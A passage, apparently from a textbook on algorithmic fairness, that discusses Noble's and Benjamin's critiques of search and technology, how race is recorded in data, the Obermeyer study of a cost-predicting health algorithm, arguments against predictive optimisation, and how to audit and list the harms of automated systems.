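Google also sold advertisements beside the results, charging advertisers for each click, and did not block explicit ones until 2014. Noble concludes that Google Search is an advertising platform that the public mistakes for something like a library. In a 2012 survey she cites, 73 per cent of search users thought most or all of what they found was accurate, and 62 per cent did not know the difference between paid and unpaid results. Google's founders had warned as graduate students that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers".

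Noble has better evidence for the influence of search optimisers than for that of Google's own advertising revenue. She writes that the advertising algorithm influences even the unpaid results, but she had no access to the software, and Google has long said that buying advertisements does not raise a site's unpaid ranking. The dates also count against a simple link between revenue and results. Pornography had dropped from the top of the results for "black girls" by August 2012, well before Google banned explicit advertisements, so the company could improve the results while still earning money from those advertisements.

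The other half of her explanation is historical. Long before search engines, the compilers of the Library of Congress subject headings and the Dewey Decimal System treated women, Black people, Jewish people and the Roma as departures from a norm. The sexualised image of Black women is older still, going back to the "Jezebel", a stereotype of promiscuity that slaveholders used to excuse rape. Noble argues that when a search engine ranks pages by popularity in a culture with this history, it passes the stereotype on and gives it more authority because the engine seems neutral.

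She calls the result "algorithmic oppression" because "error" suggests an isolated fault that the owner would want to correct. Similar faults kept appearing. In 2015 Google's photo software labelled Black people as gorillas, and in 2016 an image search for "three black teenagers" returned police mug shots, while "three white teenagers" returned wholesome pictures. Google described the mug shots as an anomaly beyond its control. But it had removed neo-Nazi pages from its results in France and Germany, where the law required it. When Jewish groups complained about antisemitic results for the word "Jew", Google posted an explanation and suggested that people search for "Jewish people".

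After the Google search for teenagers went viral, Noble asked a reporter, "If Google isn't responsible for its algorithm, then who is?" She was responding to the habit of blaming the computer, which Nissenbaum had described in 1996. Google can change the ranking and earns money from it, so it should answer for the ranking, whether or not anyone there intended the insult.

### What Google changed and what later tests found

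Noble criticised the results in *Bitch* magazine in 2012, and Google altered them about five months later. She does not claim that her article was the cause. In an interview with The Scholarly Kitchen (2018), she said Google had "quietly resolved" some of the problems she had raised, but that she had no direct relationship with the company. Google improved the results but did not publicly explain how the old ones had come about, so by Bovens's definition it was not held accountable.

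Searches for Latina and Asian girls still produced pornography after the 2012 change. Eight years later The Markup (2020), a news organisation that investigates technology, found the same association in Google's Keyword Planner, which suggests search terms for advertisers to buy. The tool offered 435 suggestions for "Black girls". Google's filter marked 203 as adult, and many of the other 232 would also have led to pornography. Most suggestions for Latina and Asian girls, and for boys of the same ethnicities, were pornographic too. The tool offered no suggestions for "White girls" or "White boys".

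Google replied that its filter had not worked as intended, and apparently blocked suggestions for every phrase combining a race or ethnicity with "girls" or "boys". It did not explain why phrases with "white" had returned no suggestions even before the block. It had handled the gorilla labels similarly, by stopping its photo service from returning any pictures tagged as gorillas. Such blocks remove the insult, but they also leave a company that wants to advertise books for Black girls without suggestions.

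Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya (2021) worked on a much larger scale than Noble. For *Beyond Algorithmic Bias*, they submitted more than 40,000 faces to Google's search-by-image tool and analysed the labels it returned. White men got more diverse and positive descriptions, while women and non-white people often got simplified or stereotyped ones. Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya link these differences to the tool's training data and the attitudes of its designers and owners, though labels alone are not enough to establish what a designer believes.

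Castleman and Korolova (2025), in *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models*, studied Noble's subject in generative AI. Adultification is the tendency to see Black girls as older, more sexual and more to blame than white girls of the same age. Between November 2024 and April 2025, they asked language models from OpenAI and Meta to rate girls of different races on traits such as "defiant" and "mature". OpenAI's GPT-4o rated Black girls lower than white girls on these traits, the reverse of the stereotype. The researchers then asked it to invent profiles for two misbehaving pupils, one with a typically Black name and one with a typically white name, and assign a suspension and a detention. It was 16 percentage points more likely to suspend the girl with the Black name. In a medical scenario, it was 20 points more likely to assign her a test for sexually transmitted infections.

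The findings varied a good deal between models. No model showed significant bias against Black girls when deciding which of two girls had committed a misdemeanour, and the older GPT-3.5 showed none in any of the four scenarios. Among four image generators, Meta's and Playground tended to make Black girls look older and to dress them more revealingly than white girls, but Stable Diffusion and FLUX showed no consistent difference. Newer models have since surpassed those in the study, so its lasting value is in its method, which revealed bias in GPT-4o that a developer would have missed by only prompting the model for opinions.

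Abeba Birhane's entry on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports a similar result. In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues found that language models associated African American dialect with old racist stereotypes even when nobody had mentioned race. Training the models on human feedback made this worse by hiding the racism without removing it.

### Do the results simply mirror users?

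LaToya Shambo, who runs the marketing firm Black Girl Digital, told The Markup that Google was reflecting the internet, where pornography companies had produced more material that Google could associate with "Black girls" than anyone writing for young Black women had. Google's spokesperson likewise said that biases in the wider culture can enter its products through data from the web.

This objection has some force. A search engine that ignored what people link to and click on would be useless, and Noble does not show how many of the people typing "black girls" wanted pornography. She replies that what is popular is not always true, and that demand would not explain why users got pornography without asking for it. The empty results for white girls are stronger evidence for her view. Pornography sites use that phrase too, so what is on the web cannot explain the difference, and the most likely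 explanation is that somebody at Google had blocked it. Once a company filters the results for one group, it can hardly say that the results for others simply reflect what is on the web.

Testing whether search results mirror society requires data on society to compare them with. *Finding the white male* (2024) audited political image searches on Google. Researchers ran 20 automated users at once in each of eleven countries, to average out random variation, and coded up to 50 images per query. Women's share in the images ranged from 22.5 to 29.2 per cent. Women hold about 27 per cent of parliamentary seats worldwide, so a low share could reflect politics, Google or both. The researchers therefore also set out to compare the images with women's place in each country's government.

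### A search engine that answers to the public

Noble wants governments to regulate large technology companies and break them up, and the public to have search engines that are not funded by advertising. She imagines an interface that would colour results by type, such as red for pornography and green for business, so that people could tell them apart and choose what they wanted. Pornography would still be available, but it would no longer be the default result when someone searches for information about girls.

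Noble's history of libraries suggests that public ownership is not enough. The Library of Congress sells no advertising, but it still used headings that she condemns. However, people could contest those headings openly, because they knew who had made the decision and where to argue about it. Students and librarians campaigned for two years against the heading "illegal aliens", and in 2016 the Library agreed to drop it. Republicans in Congress objected, and the Library did not replace the heading until 2021. Noble says less about who would govern a public search engine, or how they would stop a government from interfering with its rankings.

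### Benjamin's New Jim Code

In *Race After Technology* (2019), Benjamin extends the argument beyond search. She uses the phrase "the New Jim Code" for technology that reproduces racial inequality while its makers promote it as neutral, or even as fairer than the prejudiced people it replaces. The phrase refers to Jim Crow, the laws that enforced segregation in the American South until the 1960s, and to *The New Jim Crow*, Michelle Alexander's book on mass incarceration. Benjamin distinguishes four forms of the New Jim Code.

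In *engineered inequity*, the technology's purpose is to rank people. Benjamin's example is Beauty AI, a 2016 contest in which software judged photographs from about 6,000 entrants. Nearly all of the 44 winners were white, and only one had dark skin. The makers set out to rank human beauty and trained the software on pictures that reflected people's existing preferences, though they had not told it to prefer light skin.

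*Default discrimination* occurs when designers ignore social divisions. Google Maps once directed a driver to "Malcolm Ten Boulevard" because it read the X in Malcolm X as a Roman numeral. Benjamin treats even trivial glitches like this as clues to whose knowledge was missing when a team designed and tested its product.

Benjamin uses *coded exposure* to describe technology that fails to register Black people or that exposes them to control. For decades Kodak's laboratories calibrated colour using photographs of white women, so dark skin came out badly. Polaroid later made an identity-card camera with a button that boosted the flash, and South Africa's apartheid government used it to photograph Black people for the passbooks that restricted their movements. Because the camera could photograph dark skin well, it was more useful to the police. Benjamin's point also applies to facial recognition,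 where the *Gender Shades* audit of 2018 found the highest error rates for darker-skinned women.

Benjamin uses the term *technological benevolence* for products that offer to fix inequality. For example, Promise, a start-up backed by the rapper Jay-Z's company, sold counties an app for supervising people released from jail before trial. The app reminded them of court dates and could track where they were.

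Benjamin thinks such a fix can deepen the problem by making an unjust practice cheaper and easier to defend. A county that would not have jailed someone may be willing to track her, and she can then end up in jail for breaking the conditions. If she objects, she may sound ungrateful, because jail looks much worse. An app is a real improvement for someone who would otherwise have spent months in a cell, but it is a new form of control for someone who would have gone home with only a court date. To find out whether tracking deepens the problem, evaluators would have to know how many of those tracked belonged to each group, and Benjamin's examples do not provide that figure.

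Benjamin's "abolitionist tools" are named after the campaign against slavery and today's movement to abolish prisons. They include stories and community research as well as software, and are meant to reduce an institution's power over people, whereas a reform would make that power work more efficiently. One is Appolition, an app that collected users' spare change and put it towards bail for people in jail. Another, White-Collar Crime Risk Zones, parodied predictive policing by mapping where financial crime was likely, which drew attention to whom the police usually choose to watch. Neither replaces the institution it was made to criticise. Appolition even paid into the bail system, though the people it freed did not have to carry a tracker.

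Watson-Daniels (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Color-blind Racism*, calls Benjamin's book influential but says its ideas are hard to turn into concrete scientific questions, partly because its examples come from so many kinds of technology. A beauty contest and a passbook camera may share a history, but it is hard to say what finding would show that they don't.

### Race as a fixed attribute

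Even researchers who measure racial gaps have to decide what they mean by race. Hanna, Denton and colleagues, all four then at Google, argue in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that fairness research treats race as a fixed attribute of a person, when governments and other institutions have made the categories and keep changing them. Until 1960, for example, US census interviewers decided people's race, and then the census began asking people to state their own.

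Researchers may know little about the racial categories in their data, even in the field's best-known dispute. The journalists who reported racial bias in Northpointe's criminal risk score used records from a Florida sheriff's office. These records listed "Hispanic" as a race, though the census treats it as an ethnicity. One of the journalists later told Hanna and colleagues that he did not know how the county had classified people. A clerk may have judged by appearance, copied an older record or asked the defendant.

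These choices can change a measured gap. Suppose the invented benefits office has 1,000 honest claimants, and its software wrongly flags 120 of them. The office's clerks, judging by appearance, have recorded 200 claimants as Black and 800 as white. When a researcher asks the claimants their race, 100 of those recorded as white say they are Black. The software had wrongly flagged ten of those 100.

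| How race is recorded | Black claimants wrongly flagged | White claimants wrongly flagged | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk's judgement | 40 of 200 (20%) | 80 of 800 (10%) | 10 points |
| Claimant's own answer | 50 of 300 (16.7%) | 70 of 700 (10%) | 6.7 points |

The gap has shrunk by a third although the software has treated nobody differently, and neither figure is wrong. The clerk's categories are better for detecting whether caseworkers' reactions to people's appearance shaped the records behind the score, while the claimants' own answers would suit a study of how they vote. Hanna and colleagues recommend collecting more than one measure of race where possible and explaining the choice. They also cite research suggesting that people who lose a job or go to prison may afterwards describe themselves as darker, so a person's recorded race can depend partly on the disadvantage that researchers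 are studying.

They want researchers, who now tend to study the effects of race, to study the effects of racism instead, meaning what institutions do to people. (Benjamin reasons similarly about a US health algorithm when she says that Black patients cost less because the health system values them less.) Researchers can sometimes do this without comparing groups. One survey of American predictive policing covered thirteen places, and nine of them had fed their software data from periods when their police were under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices, which is reason enough to distrust the predictions.

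Researchers should still count by race. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court held that an employer could break the law by using tests that shut out Black applicants and had no proven connection to the job, even if it had not meant to discriminate. Bringing such a case requires racial categories and counts. France, as Noble notes, forbids storing racial markers in databases, which makes a racial gap much harder to prove there. Hanna and colleagues accept the need to count by race. They reject a proposal to replace racial categories with groups that software infers from patterns of segregation, because race, though people invented it, still shapes people's lives.

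### Colour-blindness in fairness metrics

Watson-Daniels connects this criticism to the choice of fairness metric, the quantity that researchers try to equalise across groups. She draws on the sociologist Eduardo Bonilla-Silva, who argues that colour-blind racism makes racial inequality look reasonable without appearing to be about race. People may appeal to equal opportunity while ignoring who has had opportunities, which he calls abstract liberalism. They may also describe segregation as natural, blame a group's culture for its poverty, or concede that racism exists but give it little weight.

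Abstract liberalism is the most relevant to metrics, many of which require a system to perform equally well for each group. But if police arrest Black people more readily than white people for the same conduct, a model that predicts arrests will learn that pattern, as Eubanks warned about hotline calls in Allegheny County. Equal error rates will not remove the pattern. Watson-Daniels therefore wants researchers to ask, before they choose a metric, what racial hierarchy already exists in a field and whether neutrality should be the goal there.

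She acknowledges that fairness researchers largely accept that the metric should depend on the policy goal, and that nobody has settled how to define, in technical terms, a metric that actively corrects past injustice. Her framework can make disagreement look like evasion, a weakness she does not address. She expects debate over whether a health algorithm discriminates against Black patients to shift to whether an algorithm that takes account of race is unfair to white patients. The second question may well be a diversion, but American courts take it seriously, and defenders of such an algorithm need to answer it on the merits.

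### Questions an assessor can ask

A structural explanation is easier to test if someone states its predictions in advance. If advertising drove the results Noble found, a search engine without advertising should have ranked the same web pages differently, whereas if users' demand drove them, the two engines should have ranked the pages similarly. An assessor of the benefits office could ask how it pays its software supplier. If the office pays for each flag, the ownership explanation predicts more wrongful flags there than in an office that pays a flat fee for similar software.

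The assessor can also ask which older practice the software continues and whom that practice singled out, as van Schie and colleagues did for Rotterdam. When the office measures a racial gap, she should find out who recorded each claimant's race and whether the gap remains when race is recorded differently. If the supplier says its scores only reflect the data, she can ask what it already filters out and for whose benefit.

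Noble's case suggests following up past complaints by checking whether the company explained its last correction and whether the same fault remains in its other products, as it did in Google's advertising tool. For any proposed improvement, the assessor can ask Benjamin's question of what would have happened to people without it. If the office offers to replace stopped payments with weekly check-ins by app, the assessor needs to know how many of the people checking in would otherwise have lost their payments and how many would have been left alone.

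## Asking whether the system should exist and what it should aim at

By the time a system is tested for bias, someone has already decided what it is for and which quantity it predicts. If either decision was a mistake, the system can pass the test and still do harm. The best-documented example comes from American health care, where an algorithm accurately predicted the quantity its developer had chosen and, as a result, passed over sick Black patients.

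### The health algorithm that predicted costs

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra appointments and help from dedicated nurses. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to predict which patients will need the most care. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used product with data from a large academic hospital. They had the scores, the information used to calculate them and the later medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all of them insured.

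The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict the cost of the patient's care the next year. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3 per cent for the programme. It asked the doctors of other patients in the top 45 per cent to consider the programme for them.

The researchers wanted to know whether a given score meant the same thing for both races, a property called calibration. For a score R and an outcome Y, it requires that

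E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white],

or in words, that Black and white patients with the same score have the same outcome on average. When Y was cost, the algorithm came close to passing. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. When Y was health, it failed. At the threshold for automatic referral, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

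Both results can be true because hospitals spend different amounts on equally sick people. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. They had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, but had more emergency visits and dialysis. An algorithm that predicts costs accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are.

To estimate the effect on referrals, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation that replaced healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically put forward rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent, an ideal outcome that no working model produced. The researchers also trained three models that differed only in what they predicted, and looked at the 3 per cent of patients whom each ranked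 highest.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of active chronic conditions in the top group | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group, which still accounted for a large part of the spending. The researchers call predicting costs a reasonable choice, since the programme exists partly to save money. But whoever chooses what to predict decides whom the programme is for, and a hospital that chooses the first row of this table should be ready to defend that choice.

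When the researchers contacted the developer, the company repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the fault. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. In a test, the researchers and the company replaced the target with one that combined health and cost, which cut the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. They planned to build improvements into a later version, but this result did not come from use in hospitals. The company cooperated voluntarily, and the researchers could not have forced it to change anything.

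Careful measurement exposed this fault, which is a strong reason not to dismiss measurement as a distraction. Reading the list of inputs would not have revealed the fault, because race was not on the list. Interviews would probably have missed it, since a patient who never hears from a nurse has no reason to suspect that a score was involved. The researchers found it because they compared the scores with something the developer had not tried to predict.

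### Benjamin on what the costs recorded

In a commentary in the same issue of *Science*, Benjamin praised the study for showing how a seemingly harmless choice of target could have life-threatening results, but she objected to its account of the cause. Obermeyer and colleagues had written that something about Black patients' interactions with the health system leads them to use less care, and mentioned these patients' lower trust in that system. Benjamin answered that Black patients do not cost less so much as "they are valued less", and that the medical industry has not earned their trust.

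She asks readers to imagine such a tool at Johns Hopkins Hospital in 1951, when Henrietta Lacks, a Black mother of five, arrived there with cancer. The tool underestimates her needs because hospitals had spent little on patients like her, so the staff send her home and she dies. The hospital admitted the real Lacks to its segregated ward, and she died too.

The wording affects who is held responsible. If patients' distrust explains the low spending, a hospital can respond by giving them a leaflet, but if the hospital's own conduct explains it, the hospital has to justify that conduct. The study cites a trial that fits either explanation, in which Black patients took up more preventive care when the researchers assigned them a Black doctor. Benjamin wants tools that assess how institutions produce risk, so that the public can hold those institutions accountable. A better target would send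 more Black patients to the programme, but it would not change the unequal care that came before the score or add places to the programme.

### Five traps in leaving out the surroundings

Computer scientists learn to describe a system by its inputs and outputs and to leave out everything around it, a habit they call abstraction. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) argues that this habit misleads fairness researchers, because fairness is a property of whole institutions such as courts and employers. The paper describes five traps that abstraction can lead them into.

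The *framing trap* is studying software without the people who act on its output. A developer may promise that a risk score will keep racial disparities in detention below a set level, but the promise fails if judges follow the score only some of the time. The *portability trap* is assuming that a tool will work outside the setting it was designed for. Light bulbs and generators developed in France failed in West Africa because the engineers had not considered how villagers would share a generator or pay for electricity.

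The *formalism trap* is treating fairness as a formula. An employer who fires a worker because of her race breaks the law, while one who fires her for poor work generally does not, and a formula that counts only outcomes cannot distinguish the two firings. The *ripple effect trap* is forgetting that a tool changes the institution that adopts it. Courts punish people to deter them, to rehabilitate them, and to keep dangerous people off the streets. A score for the risk of reoffending is relevant mainly to the last of these aims, and judges who see one every day may start to give that aim more weight.

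Finally, the *solutionism trap* is overlooking solutions that need no technology. A county that wants to jail fewer people before trial could buy a risk score, or it could release everyone charged with a non-violent offence without scoring them.

Selbst and colleagues suggest considering the traps in reverse order, starting with whether technology is appropriate at all. A designer who starts from the software and works outwards may never reach that question. Selbst and colleagues argue from examples and sociology, and do not test whether teams that follow this order make better decisions.

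### A lethal system that passes its tests

*A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019) is a satire in the form of an audit. In it, a company sends drones to seize old people with few friends and turns them into food. At first, the company's software selects 44.6 per cent of the white men in its test data but only about 1 per cent of some other groups. After the auditors object, the company collects data on 3,000 more people. The software then selects between 41 and 57 per cent of every group, which removes most of the disparity by marking far more people for death.

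For accountability, the drone gives each person ten seconds to object and connects anyone who objects to a company operator. Bereaved relatives have 30 days to appeal, and if their complaint is valid, the company offers them another old person at a discount. For transparency, the drone lists the variables behind its decision, such as how many birthday cards the person got from relatives.

A fairness measure compares how a system treats different groups. It cannot show that treating anyone that way is acceptable, so justifying the system requires a separate argument about its purpose. As Keyes and colleagues write, "Sometimes the problem is not how the sausage gets made". One counterexample, even an invented one, is enough to prove this. It does not show how often real auditors approve systems that should not exist, and few researchers would say that equal rates justify killing. The satire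 also mocks weak accountability, in which the company hears complaints against itself. An independent tribunal would do little better if it could only ask whether the software had classified someone correctly.

Something similar may have happened in practice. Boing Boing's *Second wave Algorithmic Accountability* retells a story from Cindy Cohn, a digital rights lawyer, that China improved its recognition of Black faces by getting an African country to share its driving-licence database. If the story is true, correcting a bias made it easier for the state to track Black people in China.

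A sequel, *Slurry-as-a-Service* (Hong, Eiger and colleagues, 2026), turns to "pluralistic alignment", research on making language models reflect the values of different communities. The company now lets each community decide whom to kill, and measures its success by how closely the deaths match local preferences. One resident is pleased to have a say in how the AI kills, though nobody has offered the option of not using it. Local approval does not fill the gap in the argument, because the people a majority would sacrifice belong to the community too. Hong, Eiger and colleagues write in a footnote that they do not think all alignment work is evil, but that treating values as a technical problem may not be enough if it lets systems do harm.

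### The case against predicting what individuals will do

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, challenge a class of systems. They define predictive optimisation as using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. Allegheny County's child welfare tool fits this definition, but Indiana's automated welfare system does not, because it applied rules that people had written. The researchers collected 47 possible examples from 387 articles, reports and web pages, and examined eight closely. These included COMPAS (Northpointe's risk score for defendants) and Optum's ImpactPro, which they identify as the health algorithm that predicted costs.

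They raise seven objections, and argue that better engineering cannot easily remove them:

- **Predictions and decisions.** An accurate prediction may not show whom to help. A student whom the software rightly expects to drop out may simply be moving to another city.
- **Proxies.** Developers often cannot observe what they care about, so they predict arrests in place of crimes, or costs in place of illness.
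- **Training data.** The data may reflect earlier treatment. One model learned that asthma patients were less likely to return to hospital, because doctors had often sent them to intensive care. A hospital that relied on the model might withhold the care that had protected them.
- **Limits to prediction.** Much of what happens to people is hard to foresee. Researchers found that a model with two variables did about as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137.
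- **Group differences.** When the predicted outcome is more common in one group than in another, a model generally cannot satisfy every definition of fairness at once.
- **Appeals.** A proper appeal takes staff time, which eats into the savings that developers advertise.
- **Strategic behaviour.** People adapt to a score. One proposed system for allocating kidneys favoured patients who would gain the most years of life. This gave patients less reason to protect their kidneys, since those whose kidneys failed younger would have had a better chance of a transplant. That was one reason the proposal failed.

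The first objection applies even to the improved health algorithm. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that a hospital wants to know which patients would benefit most from the programme, but that health systems assume these are the ones with the greatest needs.

Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are illegitimate unless the developer or deployer shows otherwise. This shifts the burden of proof without banning prediction. They would ask little of a travel agency that predicts who might want a holiday, but much more of a government that imposes a burden on people who cannot go elsewhere, as the benefits office does with its fraud score.

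Their evidence is uneven. They checked each of the eight systems against each of the seven objections, and in 34 of the 56 pairings they had only partial or circumstantial evidence. For a life insurance tool, this was true of every objection. They blame the gaps on secretive developers and a lack of research, which is plausible. Missing evidence doesn't prove that a system is flawed, but it does support their demand that developers supply the evidence.

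Defenders of prediction reply that the people and rules it replaces may be worse. Human judgement is inconsistent, costly and often biased, and officials' rules tend to be crude. The health study partly supports this reply. Doctors saw the scores alongside information from patients' records and could have corrected for the bias, but 19.2 per cent of the patients who entered the programme were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, a difference the researchers could not distinguish from chance. Picking those whom the illness model ranked as sickest within each band of scores would have given 26.9 per cent. The randomised trial of a child protection score in Colorado also supports the defenders.

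This is a good answer to anyone who wants to ban prediction outright, but a weaker one to Wang and colleagues, because a trial like Colorado's is the kind of evidence they want developers to produce. The reply also has to be shown to hold in each case. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) argues that introducing a predictive system is a change of policy and should be compared with how the bureaucracy would decide without it.

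There are also alternatives besides unaided human judgement. When Covid-19 vaccines were scarce, American authorities set priorities by broad category. They favoured older people, who were at greater risk, and put health workers near the front partly in recognition of the dangers they had faced. People could understand the categories, argue about them and plan for their turn, though such categories ignore differences in risk within each group. Wang and colleagues also suggest lotteries among everyone who meets a minimum standard, simpler models that people can check, and reforms that reduce the scarcity.

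### A power test for audits

If an audit begins after an institution has chosen its target, the auditors may certify an unjust policy. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in their August essay *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, call one version of this "bias laundering". A political choice about what to predict becomes a technical target, and an audit gives it authority, even if no auditor means to hide anything. They propose that every audit of a consequential system answer four questions.

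Auditors should ask who defined the problem, what alternatives were considered and what would happen without automation. They should also ask who controls the data, the model and the computers, and whether a public body could change supplier or switch the system off without losing essential services. They should ask who gets the benefits and who bears the errors, and count the hours claimants spend on paperwork and appeals as part of the system's performance. Finally, they should ask who can contest a decision, reach a responsible person and get a timely remedy.

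Existing frameworks partly address whether a system should exist and what it should aim at. According to Ragnedda and Ruiu, organisations using the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework document a system's purpose and decide whether to go ahead. UNESCO's ethical impact assessment covers whether adopting AI is justified, and under a British transparency standard, public bodies publish their reasons for using a system. The fundamental-rights assessments in the EU's AI Act cover the context of use and the groups affected. But some of these frameworks are voluntary, some apply only to certain organisations or systems, and others require documents without making clear who may challenge the system's purpose.

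The essay overstates its main example. It attributes the whole rise to 46.5 per cent to a better measure of need, but the model that predicted illness reached 26.7 per cent. A larger problem is that the power test has no criterion for passing. The company in the satire could truthfully say that it defined the problem, owns the drones and keeps the profits, and then carry on. Ragnedda and Ruiu also demand that affected communities be able to influence a system's aims before anyone uses it, which would be more likely to stop the company.

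### Deciding whether to go ahead

The benefits office could combine these ideas into a procedure to follow before it signs a contract. The decision belongs with someone who has the authority to refuse and will answer for the result, such as the minister responsible for benefits. Suppliers and purchasing staff can advise, but Wang and colleagues warn that agencies buying such systems often hand policy-making to the developers without realising it. The minister should hear from claimants and caseworkers before the system's aim is settled.

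The office should first state its aim without mentioning software. "Pay people what they are entitled to" is a better aim than "flag suspicious claims" because it doesn't assume a flagging system, and it also covers people whom the office underpays. If the office still wants a prediction, it should name the proxy and compare it with something closer to the aim, as Obermeyer and colleagues did. Past findings of fraud, for instance, reflect whom caseworkers chose to investigate as well as who cheated. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) offers questions of this kind for teams to discuss and document when deciding whether to build a tool.

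The office also needs evidence about the effects of acting on the scores. It can test the software's accuracy by running it for some months without acting on the results. That will not show what happens to honest claimants when their payments stop, so the office would have to find out what happened to people whose payments it has stopped before.

The case for the software depends heavily on what the office compares it with. Suppose the office can check 1,000 claims a month. Random checks would find 20 cases of fraud, a simple comparison with tax records would find 80, and the software would find 90. The supplier can truthfully advertise that its product finds four and a half times as much fraud as random checks. But it finds only ten more cases than the tax records would, and the office must weigh that gain against the price, the intrusion and the difficulty of explaining a score to a claimant.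 The office could also keep paying people while it checks their claims, which would help everyone it wrongly flags, whichever method it uses.

If the evidence is missing, the office should refuse the software, because it would impose a burden on claimants. The answer is less clear for a tool that offers help, such as extra nursing. People also suffer while an institution waits, so a small trial may be better than a refusal. An office that refuses the software is still responsible for how it treats claimants, since its caseworkers may be treating them just as unfairly without it.

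Outsiders can often tell when an office has decided in advance to adopt a system. The office may have signed the contract or announced the savings before the assessment began. It may consider only versions of the same product, or compare the software at its best with caseworkers at their worst. If nobody can name a result that would have led to refusal, the trial was probably a formality. Claims that the technology is inevitable are another warning sign. Hong and colleagues parody them through a company that insists its machines are coming anyway and discards complaints as outliers. A city can still stop after a pilot, as Amsterdam did with its fraud model. An office that refuses a system should publish its reasons, because another supplier will probably offer it similar software within a few years.

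## Listing harms and assessing impacts

An organisation that decides to go ahead with a system still needs to know whom the system could hurt and how. It can collect reports of harm from similar systems already in use, as the editors of the AI Incident Database do. These reports describe real events, but they are more likely to include harms that a journalist could notice and trace to a machine, and they are of little help with a kind of system that nobody has used yet. A team can also work through a taxonomy, a classified list of harms, and ask whether its own system could cause each one. It can also hold a workshop where developers, staff and the people concerned imagine what might go wrong. Workshops can reveal local detail, but the results depend heavily on who attends. An impact assessment can draw on all of these methods. It is a documented study, usually made before the system is used,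 of what the system may do to people and how the organisation will handle it.

### What a taxonomy yields for a hiring tool

*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023) builds a general taxonomy of harms from existing research. In February 2022, the researchers began searching a database of computing literature for phrases such as "algorithmic harm" and found 85 articles. They found another 125 sources by following up citations and searching the output of non-profit and professional bodies. After discarding 38 that were irrelevant or unavailable in full, they had 172 sources.

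Two researchers went through the sources and labelled each new kind of harm. The team then merged labels that meant the same thing, such as "physical harm" and "physical injury", and grouped the remaining labels into five classes, using the field's established terms where possible. The three classes with established names (representational, allocative and quality-of-service harms) came from only 35 labels, while the other two, interpersonal and societal harms, came from 134, which suggests that researchers had no settled vocabulary for them.

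Suppose a public hospital uses software to fill clerical jobs. Applicants upload a CV and record answers on video. The software transcribes the answers, scores each applicant for traits such as conscientiousness, and sends a manager the names of the top scorers. Using the five classes, the hospital might write down the following.

| Class of harm | What it covers | Example from the hospital's software |
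|---|---|---|
| Representational | Outputs that reinforce unjust beliefs about a social group | It guesses each applicant's sex from the video and allows only two answers |
| Allocative | Lost opportunities or money | It ranks men's CVs above equally good ones from women, who miss out on interviews and wages |
| Quality-of-service | Worse performance for some groups | It mishears some accents, so those applicants have to change how they speak |
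| Interpersonal | Damage to people's relationships, privacy, health or control over their lives | It infers a health condition that an applicant never disclosed, and she cannot contest her score |
| Societal | Damage to knowledge, culture, politics, the economy or the environment | Many employers buy it, and they all turn away the same people |

The hospital would get a much shorter list if it asked only whether the software discriminates. Some of these harms are well documented. One study of speech recognition found a word error rate of 35 per cent for Black speakers and 19 per cent for white speakers. The harm in the last row is the hardest for the hospital to act on. If fifty employers use the same software, an applicant it misjudges may be shut out of all fifty jobs, but each employer has turned down only one person.

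The list also has gaps. Shelby and colleagues define allocative harms as those that fall on historically marginalised groups, so a team that followed the definition strictly could leave out harms to other people. For example, *A relationship and not a thing* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2022) describes how German journalists tested software that scored video interviews and found that adding a bookcase to the background changed the personality scores. Someone who lost a job because they had no bookcase behind them would be harmed whether or not they belonged to a marginalised group.

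Harms also overlap. If the software mishears an applicant, she may get a low score and then no interview, so one mistake falls into two classes. Counting the entries therefore makes little sense, and Shelby and colleagues warn against using the taxonomy to calculate how harmful a system is overall. They add that their sources were mostly academic, in English and Western in outlook, and that they left out the work of community campaigners. They also say that any such list can narrow its users' imagination.

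They finished collecting their material in July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released. Chaturvedi and colleagues' LAAF now sorts the harms of language models by stage. If the hospital's software used a language model to summarise CVs and credited someone with a qualification she didn't have, sorting by stage would help show whether the model's developer, the firm that adapted it or the hospital was at fault.

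### How an impact drifts away from a harm

*Assembling Accountability*, a 2021 report by Emanuel Moss and colleagues at the American research institute Data & Society, distinguishes "harm" from "impact", though people often use the words interchangeably. A harm is something people live through, while an impact is something institutions define so that they can measure it, make somebody responsible for it and act on it. In hiring, the impact might be a difference in error rates between men and women, and the harm is being unfairly shut out of a job.

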